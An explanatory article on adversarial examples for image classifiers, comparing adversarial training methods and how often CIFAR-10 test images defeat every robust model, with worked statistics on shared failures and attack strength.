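# Adversarial examples that defeat every robust model: how common they are across adversarial training methods and how they transfer between robust models

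## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where changing each pixel by a few brightness levels can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains a model on these altered images. Such "robust" models resist attacks far better than ordinary ones, but on CIFAR-10, the dataset with the most published robust models, attacks still fool even the best of them on about a quarter of the test images. Models trained by different methods also tend to fail on the same images, and an input that fools one robust model often fools another. The cause could lie in the individual methods, in the training goal they share, or in the images and their labels.

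### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier takes an image, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the model's prediction. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, usually written θ, to reduce a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

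*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, defines a successful adversarial perturbation as one that belongs to a set of allowed changes and, when added to the image, gives a wrong class the highest logit. Most studies define that set with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single value in the image. The perturbation budget ε caps this norm, so all the values may change at once, but none by more than ε.

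CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255. The customary budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs in 1,000 classes, the customary budget is 4/255. Croce and colleagues explain that researchers chose these limits so that the true label should stay the same for every image an attacker can produce within them. Researchers assumed this when they set the budgets and did not check it image by image.

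### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each image. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, write the objective, which goes back to work by Madry and colleagues, as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{P}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big).$$

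Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its label, $\mathcal{P}(x_i)$ is the set of images within the budget around $x_i$, $h_\theta$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the altered image $x_i'$ on which the current model's loss is highest. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters $\theta$ so that the model classifies even these images correctly. The loss on $x_i'$ is computed with $y_i$, the label of the unaltered image.

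No practical method solves the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximate attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest one, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method needs one gradient computation and treats the loss as linear across the whole budget.

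Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slope each time. One step is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{P}(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\,\mathcal{L}(h_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size, often 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The operator Π is the projection: it pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keeps all values within the valid range for pixels. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. A number after the name gives the count of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten. PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the full parameters and gradients of the model it is trying to fool.

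### Four versions of the loss

Wang and colleagues compare four adversarial training methods in the experiments that prompted much of the current discussion. All four use the min-max idea but have different loss functions.

PGD-AT, the basic form of adversarial training, uses PGD to find an altered image that raises the cross-entropy, then trains the model to give that image its original label. The training loss need not include the unaltered image.

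TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}(h_\theta(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$. The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities on the altered image differ from those on the clean one. During training, the attack searches for an altered image that makes this divergence large. The weight β controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

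MART, from a 2020 paper on misclassified examples, is motivated by the fact that a model in training already gets some clean images wrong. It applies cross-entropy to the altered image, with an extra penalty on the most probable wrong class. It also adds a divergence term like the one in TRADES, multiplied by one minus the model's probability for the correct label on the clean image, so that images where this probability is low count for more.

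Consistency-AT makes two randomly augmented copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring, and attacks each copy separately. It trains on both with the usual adversarial loss. It also penalises differences between the model's probabilities on the two attacked copies, to reduce overfitting to the perturbations seen in training.

All four methods train the model to give the perturbed image its original label. In PGD-AT, MART and Consistency-AT, the loss on that image uses the label directly. TRADES uses it indirectly. Its first term ties the clean image to its label and its second ties the perturbed image to the clean one, so a model that drove both terms to zero would give both images the original label. Wang and colleagues think this requirement is too strict and propose adding "dummy" classes to relax it.

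### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A mistake on the unperturbed image, called a clean error, also lowers robust accuracy because the budget allows leaving the image unchanged. Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible because, as Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard for ℓp budgets even for networks with a single layer.

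Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and reporting the share of images the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack produces a perturbation that anyone can check, but a failed attack may have missed one within the budget that fools the model. The reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can succeed on a given image, but this bound is often far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained for certification.

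How far the reported figure overshoots depends on the attack. PGD-10 runs one search, with one loss and a fixed step size, and stops after ten steps. AutoAttack, the standard test since 2020, runs four attacks in sequence and passes to each only the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
- The second is the same search with a loss based on differences between logits, scaled so that a model cannot blunt the attack merely by multiplying all its logits by a constant.
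- The third, a targeted form of an attack called FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer to a chosen wrong class.
- The last, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients, which helps against models whose gradients mislead the other three.

A small worked example in the leaderboard's software documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, shows this sequence. The model correctly classifies 46 of 50 unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. Under simple PGD, it still classifies 29 correctly, or 58%. The first part of AutoAttack breaks 19 of the 46, leaving 27, and the second breaks one more, leaving 26, or 52%. Three images were therefore wrongly counted as robust under simple PGD, though fifty images are far too few to estimate the model's robustness.

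The gap persists on a full test in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which includes results for a defence called FTA2C on a WideResNet-34-10, a large convolutional network common in this literature. The model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 52.70% under PGD-20, 51.07% under PGD-100 and 48.10% under AutoAttack. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and switching to AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, lowered it by about another three. Weaker attacks overstate robust accuracy and therefore undercount failures. A study that uses PGD-10 will report too few fooled images for any single model, because a stronger attack would fool some of the images it records as defended.

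### RobustBench and the current ceilings

Croce and colleagues started the RobustBench leaderboard because published defences often turned out weaker than their authors believed. It runs AutoAttack on each submitted model and lists the model's clean and robust accuracy. It admits only models that have usable gradients, give the same output for the same input and do not run an optimisation loop to reach an answer, since defences outside those limits often make the attack fail without making the model much more robust. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy obtained by any attack.

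The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench depends on whether the ranking counts attacks adapted to a specific model. Counting such attacks, the best model at 8/255 in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification lowers this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy, so it puts MeanSparse first.

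Of the 10,000 test images, the best listed model misclassifies 632 without any attack and another 1,997 under attack. An ordinary WideResNet on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Robust accuracy is 44.04% for the original PGD-AT model, 53.08% for TRADES and 56.29% for MART, but these figures are not a fair comparison of the methods, because the networks differ and MART used extra training data.

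The list is also out of date. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at this budget, none published after 2024, and at least one stronger result is missing. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues used TRADES and synthetic images to train a vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolution. It reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. About 75% is therefore the practical ceiling for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for now.

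For ImageNet at 4/255, the highest robust accuracy in the table in RobustBench's documentation is 59.68%, from a transformer with 78.62% clean accuracy. Those files last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Here too, a higher figure exists outside the table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model with one billion parameters, trained on a dataset of one billion images.

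### Different models, the same mistakes

Evidence that models share failures predates all of these methods. Szegedy and colleagues found that an adversarial example made for one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or trained on a different subset of the data. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues added that when several models misclassify the same adversarial example, they often agree on the wrong class. Independent accidents of training are unlikely to produce that agreement, and Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the models were all learning much the same, roughly linear function of the pixels.

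The same paper reports an early test of adversarial training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Fast-gradient attacks made an ordinary network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. An adversarially trained network of the same kind misclassified only 17.9% when the attacks were aimed directly at it. Examples made for the ordinary network fooled the trained one slightly more often, 19.6% of the time, so the direct attack must have missed some perturbations that work.

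That training used a single-step attack on a simple dataset, and the comparison was between one robust network and one ordinary one. PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT train against a much stronger attack, but each still leaves a large share of CIFAR-10 images vulnerable. If the methods failed on different images, choosing or combining them better could remove many of the failures. Failures on the same images would instead come from something the methods have in common.

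## What it means for an example to defeat every robust model

"This example defeats every robust model" can describe two different findings. An attacker may be able to fool every model in a group by altering the same photograph differently for each one, or may have a single altered photograph that fools them all. Only the second finding shows that the models share a weak spot. Most published counts show only that separate attacks succeed.

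### Separate perturbations or one shared perturbation

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a notation that makes the difference exact. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of perturbations within the budget. For an image $x$ with label $y$, collect the perturbations that fool model $f_i$:

$$\mathcal{S}_i = \{\delta \in \mathcal{S} : f_i(x+\delta) \neq y\}.$$

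An image is **always-failed** for a set of $k$ models if none of the sets $\mathcal{S}_1, \dots, \mathcal{S}_k$ is empty. For every model there is a perturbation that fools it:

$$\forall i \;\, \exists\, \delta \in \mathcal{S} : \; f_i(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

A **common adversarial input** exists if those sets have a member in common. There is one perturbation that fools every model:

$$\exists\, \delta \in \mathcal{S} \;\, \forall i : \; f_i(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

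An image is always-failed if, for every model, at least one allowed perturbation of the image fools that model. It has a common adversarial input if a single allowed perturbation fools all the models. An image with a common adversarial input is therefore always-failed, but an always-failed image may not have a common adversarial input, because it may take different perturbations to fool different models.

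For example, one pixel in a greyscale image might have the value 128. Model A classifies the image correctly when that pixel is below 134, and model B does so when it is above 122, so both are right about the original. An attacker with a budget of eight levels can set the pixel anywhere from 120 to 136. Raising it to 134 fools only A, and lowering it to 122 fools only B. The image is therefore always-failed, but it has no common adversarial input, because no value is both at least 134 and at most 122.

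This depends on the two weaknesses conflicting. Suppose instead that B fails when a different pixel rises by six levels. The ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel's change separately, so the attacker can raise both pixels by six and fool both models at once. The ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line length of the whole change. Each alteration alone has length 6, but the two together have length about 8.5, which exceeds a budget of 8, so the same two models have no common adversarial input.

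Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, use the term "feasible misclassification set" for a region within the perturbation budget where every classifier is wrong. They note that one can construct cases with no such region for any budget, but one often existed in their image classification experiments. For two models, Dbouk and Shanbhag list five situations: the attacker can fool neither, only A, only B, both but never with the same perturbation, or both with a shared one. A count of the images on which every model can be fooled does not distinguish between the last two. Dbouk and Shanbhag expect it to be hard to make the models' weaknesses disjoint on many images, because perturbations tend to transfer between models.

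To count always-failed images, researchers attack each model separately. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, did this for 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, and Wang and colleagues did it for the four methods described above. Neither count shows that a common adversarial input exists for any image, since each attack produced its own perturbation. Showing that takes one fixed altered image that every model gets wrong. A researcher can build it on one model and try it on the others, or search against all of them together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, write the joint search as

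$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \max_{i} \; F_i(\delta),$$

where $F_i$ is an attack loss that falls as the perturbation gets closer to fooling model $i$. The maximum directs the search at whichever model is hardest to fool. A search that minimised the average loss could fool most of the models by a wide margin and leave one correct. As with attacks on a single model, a failed search does not prove that no such perturbation exists.

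Images that every model fails on may not have a single perturbation that fools all the models. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a network and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the combined output of four other copies, trained identically from different random starting points. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, many of the smallest successful perturbations exploited weaknesses specific to that network and hardly affected the other copies. Larger perturbations mostly altered features that all the copies relied on. For an adversarially trained network, the attack needed about 32/255 to alter such features enough, four times the usual budget of 8/255. Separate successes against several models at 8/255 are therefore weak evidence of a shared perturbation, which has to be tested for directly.

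### Clean errors, universal perturbations and hard images

Clean errors, where a model misclassifies the original image, count as failures under any attack. If every model in the set misclassifies the original, the image is always-failed and the unaltered photograph is itself a "common adversarial input". An image is also always-failed if some models misclassify the original and the attack fools the rest. Both cases inflate the count with errors that have little to do with robustness.

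The inflation can be large because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The four CIFAR-10 models in Wang and colleagues' main comparison have clean accuracies between 77.93% and 83.42%, so each misclassifies between 1,658 and 2,207 of the 10,000 test images without an attack. All four could misclassify up to 1,658 of the same images without an attack, and Wang and colleagues do not describe removing such images from the always-failed count.

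The usual remedy is to keep only the images that every model classifies correctly when unaltered, then calculate the fraction of these that are always-failed images. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) requires, in its definition of an input that fools several networks, that each network classify the original correctly. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) repeated a comparison of 18 ImageNet models on the 327 images that all 18 classified correctly. Schwinn and colleagues applied the filter when choosing example pictures, but their main count covers all 10,000 test images.

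If the filter keeps only images that every model classifies correctly without an attack, one inaccurate model can cause it to remove many images that the others get right, and the remaining images are likely to be easier than average. A milder filter drops only the images that every model gets wrong without an attack. This keeps more data, but it also keeps images that one model misclassifies without an attack and the others misclassify only when attacked.

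In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one perturbation that changes a network's answer on most images. Such a **universal perturbation** must fool one model on many images, whereas a common adversarial input starts from one image and must fool many models. In the min-max search above, this means letting $i$ run over images instead of models.

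A universal perturbation can also transfer between models. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19, an ordinary ImageNet network, changed the answers of five other networks on more than 53% of images each. These rates were measured separately for each network, so the affected images may differ between networks. The test also counts any changed answer as a success, even if the change corrects a mistake.

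Some images are **hard to learn**, meaning that training does not readily fit them, but this differs from being always-failed, which depends on how a group of finished models performs under attack. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compared a model trained with the 5,000 hardest training examples to one trained without them, testing both on those examples. The model trained with them could reach high robust accuracy on them by memorising them individually. An image can therefore be hard to learn and still withstand attack, at least if it was in the training data. Memorisation gave no general robustness, since adversarial training on 10,000 hard examples alone produced a model with 8.68% robust accuracy, worse than random guessing. Ordinary training on the same kind of data reached 77.60% accuracy.

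### Why every count depends on the models, the attack and the budget

Adding a model to the set cannot increase the number of always-failed images, because the attack must also fool the new model on each of them. The same limit applies to the number of common adversarial inputs and of always-defended images, on which the attack fools no model in the set. If a study filters out clean errors, the number of always-failed images still cannot rise, but their share can, because the new model can also reduce the number of images kept.

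The choice of models can affect the always-failed and always-defended sets very differently. Schwinn and colleagues analysed 19 models but left two out of their count because strong attacks broke them almost completely. One of the two classified only five of 10,000 images correctly (0.05%) under the attack used for the count. Including it would have removed at most five images from the always-failed set but left at most five in the always-defended set.

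A stronger attack has the opposite effect, because it finds perturbations that a weaker one missed. The other omitted model had 52.33% accuracy against an attack using the cross-entropy loss, 21.33% with a loss based on differences between logits, and 7.54% with a new loss that Schwinn and colleagues call Jitter. More steps and several restarts reduced accuracy under Jitter to 1.03%. A count based on the cross-entropy attack would have treated more than half of the test images as safe on this model and excluded them from the always-failed set.

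An attack that lowers average accuracy more than another can still fail on some images that the other breaks. The ranking of attacks can also change with the model. Cross-entropy was more effective than the logit-difference loss against some of the 19 models and less effective against others. The safe procedure is to run several attacks, as AutoAttack does, and count a model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Adding an attack may then enlarge the always-failed set but cannot shrink it.

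A larger budget also never removes an image from the always-failed set, since every perturbation within 4/255 is within 8/255 too. At a budget of zero, the set contains only the images that every model misclassifies without any perturbation. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so every image is always-failed unless some model predicts the same class for all inputs. An always-failed share therefore can't be interpreted without its budget. In practice, an approximate search at 8/255 may miss a perturbation that it found at 4/255, so a careful comparison also counts the successes at 4/255 as successes at 8/255.

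For a fixed set of models and a fixed budget, the reported number of images that every model fails on is a lower bound, because a better attack may find more. Among the images that the attack broke, the same number is an upper bound on how many defeat all robust models, including those that nobody has trained yet, because each new model may classify some of them correctly.

The claim that no robust model could ever classify an image correctly under attack is false for any correctly labelled image. A program that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly robust on every cat, and adding ten such programs, one for each CIFAR-10 class, to the models tested would leave no image that every model fails on. These programs are useless as classifiers, so the claim has to be limited to models that also reach a reasonable accuracy. Even then, it extrapolates from a few published models to all that could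 exist. The published models are not a random sample, because researchers trained them on much the same data, with similar networks and closely related losses. If seventeen of them fail on an image, another model of that kind will probably fail too, but those failures are much weaker evidence about a model built on a different principle.

### How much overlap to expect

Two models that each fail on half of the images will share some failures even if the failures have nothing to do with each other. Judging a measured overlap therefore requires the models' individual error rates. Write $e_i$ for the share of images on which model $i$ fails, and $A$ for the always-failed share. Then

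$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i - (k-1)\Big) \;\le\; A \;\le\; \min_i e_i .$$

The upper bound holds because every always-failed image is among the failures of the best model. The lower bound holds because each model classifies a share $1-e_i$ of the images correctly under attack, so the share that at least one model gets right is at most the sum of these shares. The always-failed share is therefore at least one minus that sum, which rearranges to the expression above. If the models fail independently, $A$ equals the product $e_1 e_2 \cdots e_k$.

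The following invented results, for three models and ten images, show how to use these figures.

| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean error | clean error | clean error |
| 2 | clean error | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| 3 | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| 4 | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | correct |
| 5 | attack succeeds | correct | correct |
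| 6 | correct | attack succeeds | correct |
| 7 | correct | correct | attack succeeds |
| 8, 9, 10 | correct | correct | correct |

If clean errors count as failures, A and B each fail on five of the ten images and C fails on four. The ceiling on the share of images that defeat all three models is therefore 40%. The floor is zero, because the error rates add up to 1.4, which is less than 2. Independent failures would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%, or one image. The actual share is 30% (images 1, 2 and 3), which is three times the independence figure and three quarters of the ceiling.

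Removing every image with a clean error leaves images 3 to 10. Image 3 is the only always-failed image left, so the always-failed share falls from 30% to 12.5%. The ceiling falls to 25%, because C now fails on two of the eight images, and the independence figure falls to about 3.5%. The overlap is still more than three times the independence figure, but it is now only half the ceiling.

Either comparison can mislead if it appears alone. Suppose three weak models each fail on 90% of images, and all three fail on 73%. That is more than four fifths of the ceiling, but independent failures would give almost the same figure, 72.9%. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures shared failure by the ratio to the independence figure. This ratio can mislead because its largest possible value depends on the error rates. In the table above, before clean errors are removed,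 it cannot exceed 4, whereas for three models that each fail on 10% of images it can reach 100. A ratio of 3 would therefore mean close to complete overlap in the table but only slight overlap for those three models.

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), is a standard measure for pairs of models. It takes the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible excess over chance, so that 0 means independence and 1 means identical patterns of error. Models A and B agree in this sense on eight of the ten images, against five expected by chance, so their error consistency is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that for equally accurate models this number equals the share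 of outcomes that one model would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement. They also warn that unequal accuracies limit how high it can go. A and C could reach at most 0.8, even if A failed on every image that C failed on.

Klein and colleagues recommend computing a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing images at random from the test set and recalculating the measure. In their simulations, the interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, so ten images would be far too few. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a share near 30% has a sampling error of only about one percentage point. The larger uncertainty is how the share would change with other models, which resampling the images does not measure.

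An overlap above the independence figure shows that failures cluster on certain images, but not why. Suppose that half of the images are difficult and fool each of three models with probability 0.8, the other half do so with probability 0.2, and the models' failures are otherwise independent. Each model then fails on 50% of images. If failures were independent across the whole test set, all three models would fail on 12.5% of images. They actually all fail on 26%, the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, so variation in difficulty alone roughly doubles the overlap. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, still use independence as the baseline. They argue that difficulty depends on who or what is classifying, and that correcting for it would build one group's difficulties into the measure.

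Their data also show that this kind of clustering occurs without an attacker. Three commercial speech recognition systems made errors on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings in a set of spoken digits. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. All eleven datasets that Toups and colleagues examined had more shared failures than independent errors would produce. A similar excess of shared failures among robust image classifiers is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a fault in adversarial training.

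Under PGD-10, the four CIFAR-10 models of Wang and colleagues each fail on between 46.39% and 48.19% of test images, counting images they misclassify without an attack. The share of images that all four fail on could be anywhere from zero to 46.39%, and it would be about 5% if the models failed independently. The upper limit depends on which models are included, and adding the best RobustBench model would lower it to about 26% or less.

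## How many images defeat every robust model

The largest published count covers 17 robust models, and about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images defeat all of them. In a later count, for four models that differ only in their training method, the share is up to 40%. Both counts include any image on which every model fails, even if each model is fooled by a different adversarial version of it.

### Seventeen published models

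Schwinn and colleagues attacked each of 17 models from RobustBench with APGD-DLR, the second of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Of the 10,000 test images, 2,471 defeated all 17 models and 3,319 defeated none. The other 4,210 defeated at least one model but not all.

The models' accuracies under this attack range from 47.05% to 63.92%. If the models failed independently, we would expect about 0.009 images to defeat every model and about 0.5 to defeat none.

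With so many models, though, the overlap can easily exceed what independence predicts. Differences in difficulty between images could also produce a large overlap, but only if they were extreme. Suppose each image had its own fixed chance of defeating a model, the same for all 17. The models fail on 44.2% of images on average. For all of them to fail on 24.7%, some images would need at least a 96% chance of defeating any given model.

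The number of images that defeat every model can be at most 3,608, the number the strongest model fails on. The actual count is 68% of that maximum. At least one weaker model correctly classifies each of the other 1,137 images, so a stronger robust model does not always classify correctly everything that weaker ones do.

In the same data, the 17 models fail 75,124 times in total, and 56% of these failures are on the 2,471 images that defeat every model. The contested images defeat about eight of the 17 models on average.

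### Four training methods on one network

The 17 models differ in many ways, including network, training data and loss. Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training the same small convolutional network, a ResNet-18, with PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT. All four models had the same training images, basic cropping and flipping, and 130-epoch schedule. The attack was PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255.

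On more than 80% of the test images, the four models either all failed or all withstood the attack. If the models failed independently, this would happen on only 12.7% of images, with all four failing on 5.0% and none failing on 7.7%.

Wang and colleagues report that "up to 40%" of adversarial versions of the CIFAR-10 test images defeat every model. This figure covers the test images in general, not one especially vulnerable class, but it is a rounded maximum. Their bar chart gives the actual counts of images that beat zero, one, two, three or four models.

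The models' accuracies show whether 40% is plausible. Under PGD-10 they are 51.81% for PGD-AT, 52.14% for TRADES, 53.61% for MART and 53.20% for Consistency-AT, so the four failure rates add up to 189.24%. Let $A$ be the share of images on which all four models fail and $M$ the share on which they split. An always-failed image contributes four failures to the total, and a split image contributes between one and three. Therefore

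$$4A + M \;\le\; 189.24\% \;\le\; 4A + 3M.$$

The models agree on more than 80% of images, so $M$ is below 20% and, by the right-hand inequality, $A$ is above 32.3%. $A$ can be at most 46.39%, the failure rate of the best model. If $M$ were 20% and the split images defeated two of the four models on average, $A$ would be 37.3%. A figure of 40% is well within these limits. The accuracies are averages over three training runs, so the limits for the particular models in the chart may differ slightly.

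The lowest value, 32.3%, is more than six times the independence figure and 70% of the ceiling. A share of 40% would be 86% of the ceiling. Switching between these four losses therefore changes little about which images fail. Two models trained by the same method from different random starting points would also disagree on some images. If they disagreed about as often as models trained with these four losses, the choice of method would hardly affect which images fail. Wang and colleagues trained each method three times, so the models for that comparison exist.

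Wang and colleagues write that they show the widespread existence of always-failed images "for the first time", but the count by Schwinn and colleagues came three years earlier, covered more than four times as many models and used a stronger attack. The general idea was also in print by 2023. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) measures the smallest perturbation that changes each model's answer on an image. It calls an image universally robust if this perturbation is above a threshold for every model in a group, and universally attackable if it is below a second, lower threshold for every model. Wang and colleagues' contribution was to hold the network and data fixed while changing the training method. They also tested whether inputs built on one of the models fool the others, and took the overlap as evidence that the shared training objective is too strict.

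### Two models trained on different principles

A third result includes a model trained without adversarial examples. Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, gave each class a fixed point in a 100-dimensional output space and spread these points far apart. They then trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered images to place each image near the point for its class. They hoped this would prevent a small perturbation from moving an image to another class.

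They found that this network and a published, adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 had over 65% of their misclassified adversarial examples in common. The most frequent wrong answer was also the same for six of the ten classes.

This overlap is less striking than it looks. Under PGD with 20 steps, the first model has an accuracy of 51.3% and the second 56.1%, so they fail on 48.7% and 43.9% of images. If those failures were independent, both models would fail on 21.4% of the test set. The wording leaves open whether the 65% is a share of the first model's failures, the second model's failures, or all images that defeat either model. The joint failure rate would be 31.7%, 28.5% or 36.5% respectively, which is higher than independence predicts but less than twice as high.

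The first model's robustness is also uncertain. In Serban and colleagues' comparison, an earlier defence by Mustafa and colleagues, which also separated the classes in the output space, has 42.6% accuracy under PGD. The same model has 0.05% accuracy under APGD-DLR, and Schwinn and colleagues left it out of their count. If a stronger attack broke the newer defence in the same way, the newer defence would fail on almost every image. It would then share nearly all of the adversarially trained model's failures, even if the two models had no weakness in common. The result suggests that the overlap extends beyond adversarial training, but it needs repeating with a stronger attack.

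### Why the two main counts differ

The figures of a quarter and 40% of the test set are compatible because they describe different groups of models. The groups differ most in their best models. The strongest of the 17 models withstands the attack on 63.92% of images, so at most 36.1% of images can defeat all 17. The strongest of the four withstands it on 53.61%, so at most 46.4% can defeat all four.

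Extra training data accounts for much of that gap. Six of the 17 models, including the five most robust, used data beyond the CIFAR-10 training set. The best model without extra data has an accuracy of 57.60%, so at most 42.4% of images could defeat every model trained without it. None of the four models trained by Wang and colleagues used extra data.

The number of images that defeat every model also depends on how many models are tested. A group of 17 will usually have fewer such images than a group of four, even if the models are equally strong.

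The choice of attack has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues used PGD-10, which is weaker than APGD-DLR. With APGD-DLR, their always-failed share would probably have been higher and the difference between the counts larger.

### Weak attacks, clean errors and similar networks

AutoAttack finds failures that PGD-10 misses, lowering the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' four models to between 46.70% and 47.72%. Accuracy falls most for MART, by 6.9 percentage points, and least for TRADES, by 4.5. At most 52.3% of images can therefore defeat all four models, up from 46.4% under PGD-10. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest PGD-10 accuracy during training, which slightly inflates the models' accuracy under that attack.

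The 17-model count is also too low, though probably by less than the four-model count. Schwinn and colleagues' own attack loss, Jitter, lowers all 17 models' accuracies by another 0.2 to 3.4 points. The strongest model's accuracy drops only from 63.92% to 63.31%, so the ceiling on the count barely changes.

A stronger attack would probably add images to these sets without changing the general kinds of images they contain. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* ranks images by the smallest perturbation that defeats a model, and different attacks produce almost the same ranking. The images a stronger attack adds should therefore mostly be ones that were already close to failing.

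Clean errors push the counts up instead. Wang and colleagues' four models can share at most 1,658 clean errors, and the agreement rate implies an always-failed share of at least 32.3%. If both values are at these limits, removing the shared clean errors leaves 8,342 images, and at least 18.9% of these would still defeat all four models. If the models failed independently, only 1.8% would. Shared clean errors can therefore explain part of the always-failed share, but not its excess over what independent failures would give. Some of the remaining images may be clean errors for one or two of the models, and this calculation cannot remove those.

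The models' similarity is harder to correct for. All four of Wang and colleagues' models are ResNet-18s trained on the same images, so the overlap in their failures could reflect the limits of one small network. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives some evidence against this. It averages the loss on the attacked version of each image over the whole of training, then scores the image by how its average compares with those of other images. The score depends mainly on the data and the type of perturbation, and hardly at all on architecture or the length of training. The hardest images for one network should therefore be among the hardest for another.

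Even if the ranking of images by difficulty stays the same, a stronger network may classify more of them correctly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, moving from ResNet-18 to the larger WideResNet-28-10 raised AutoAttack accuracy by about four points on average across the four methods, which lowered the ceiling from 52.3% to 48.1%.

A stable ranking across architectures also doesn't show whether the failures come from the images themselves or from the training data. Nearly all of these models learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. If those include few examples of some unusual kind of cat, every model may fail on such cats for that reason alone. The six models trained with extra data weaken this explanation a little, since 2,471 images still defeated them along with the rest.

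### The highest share possible in 2026

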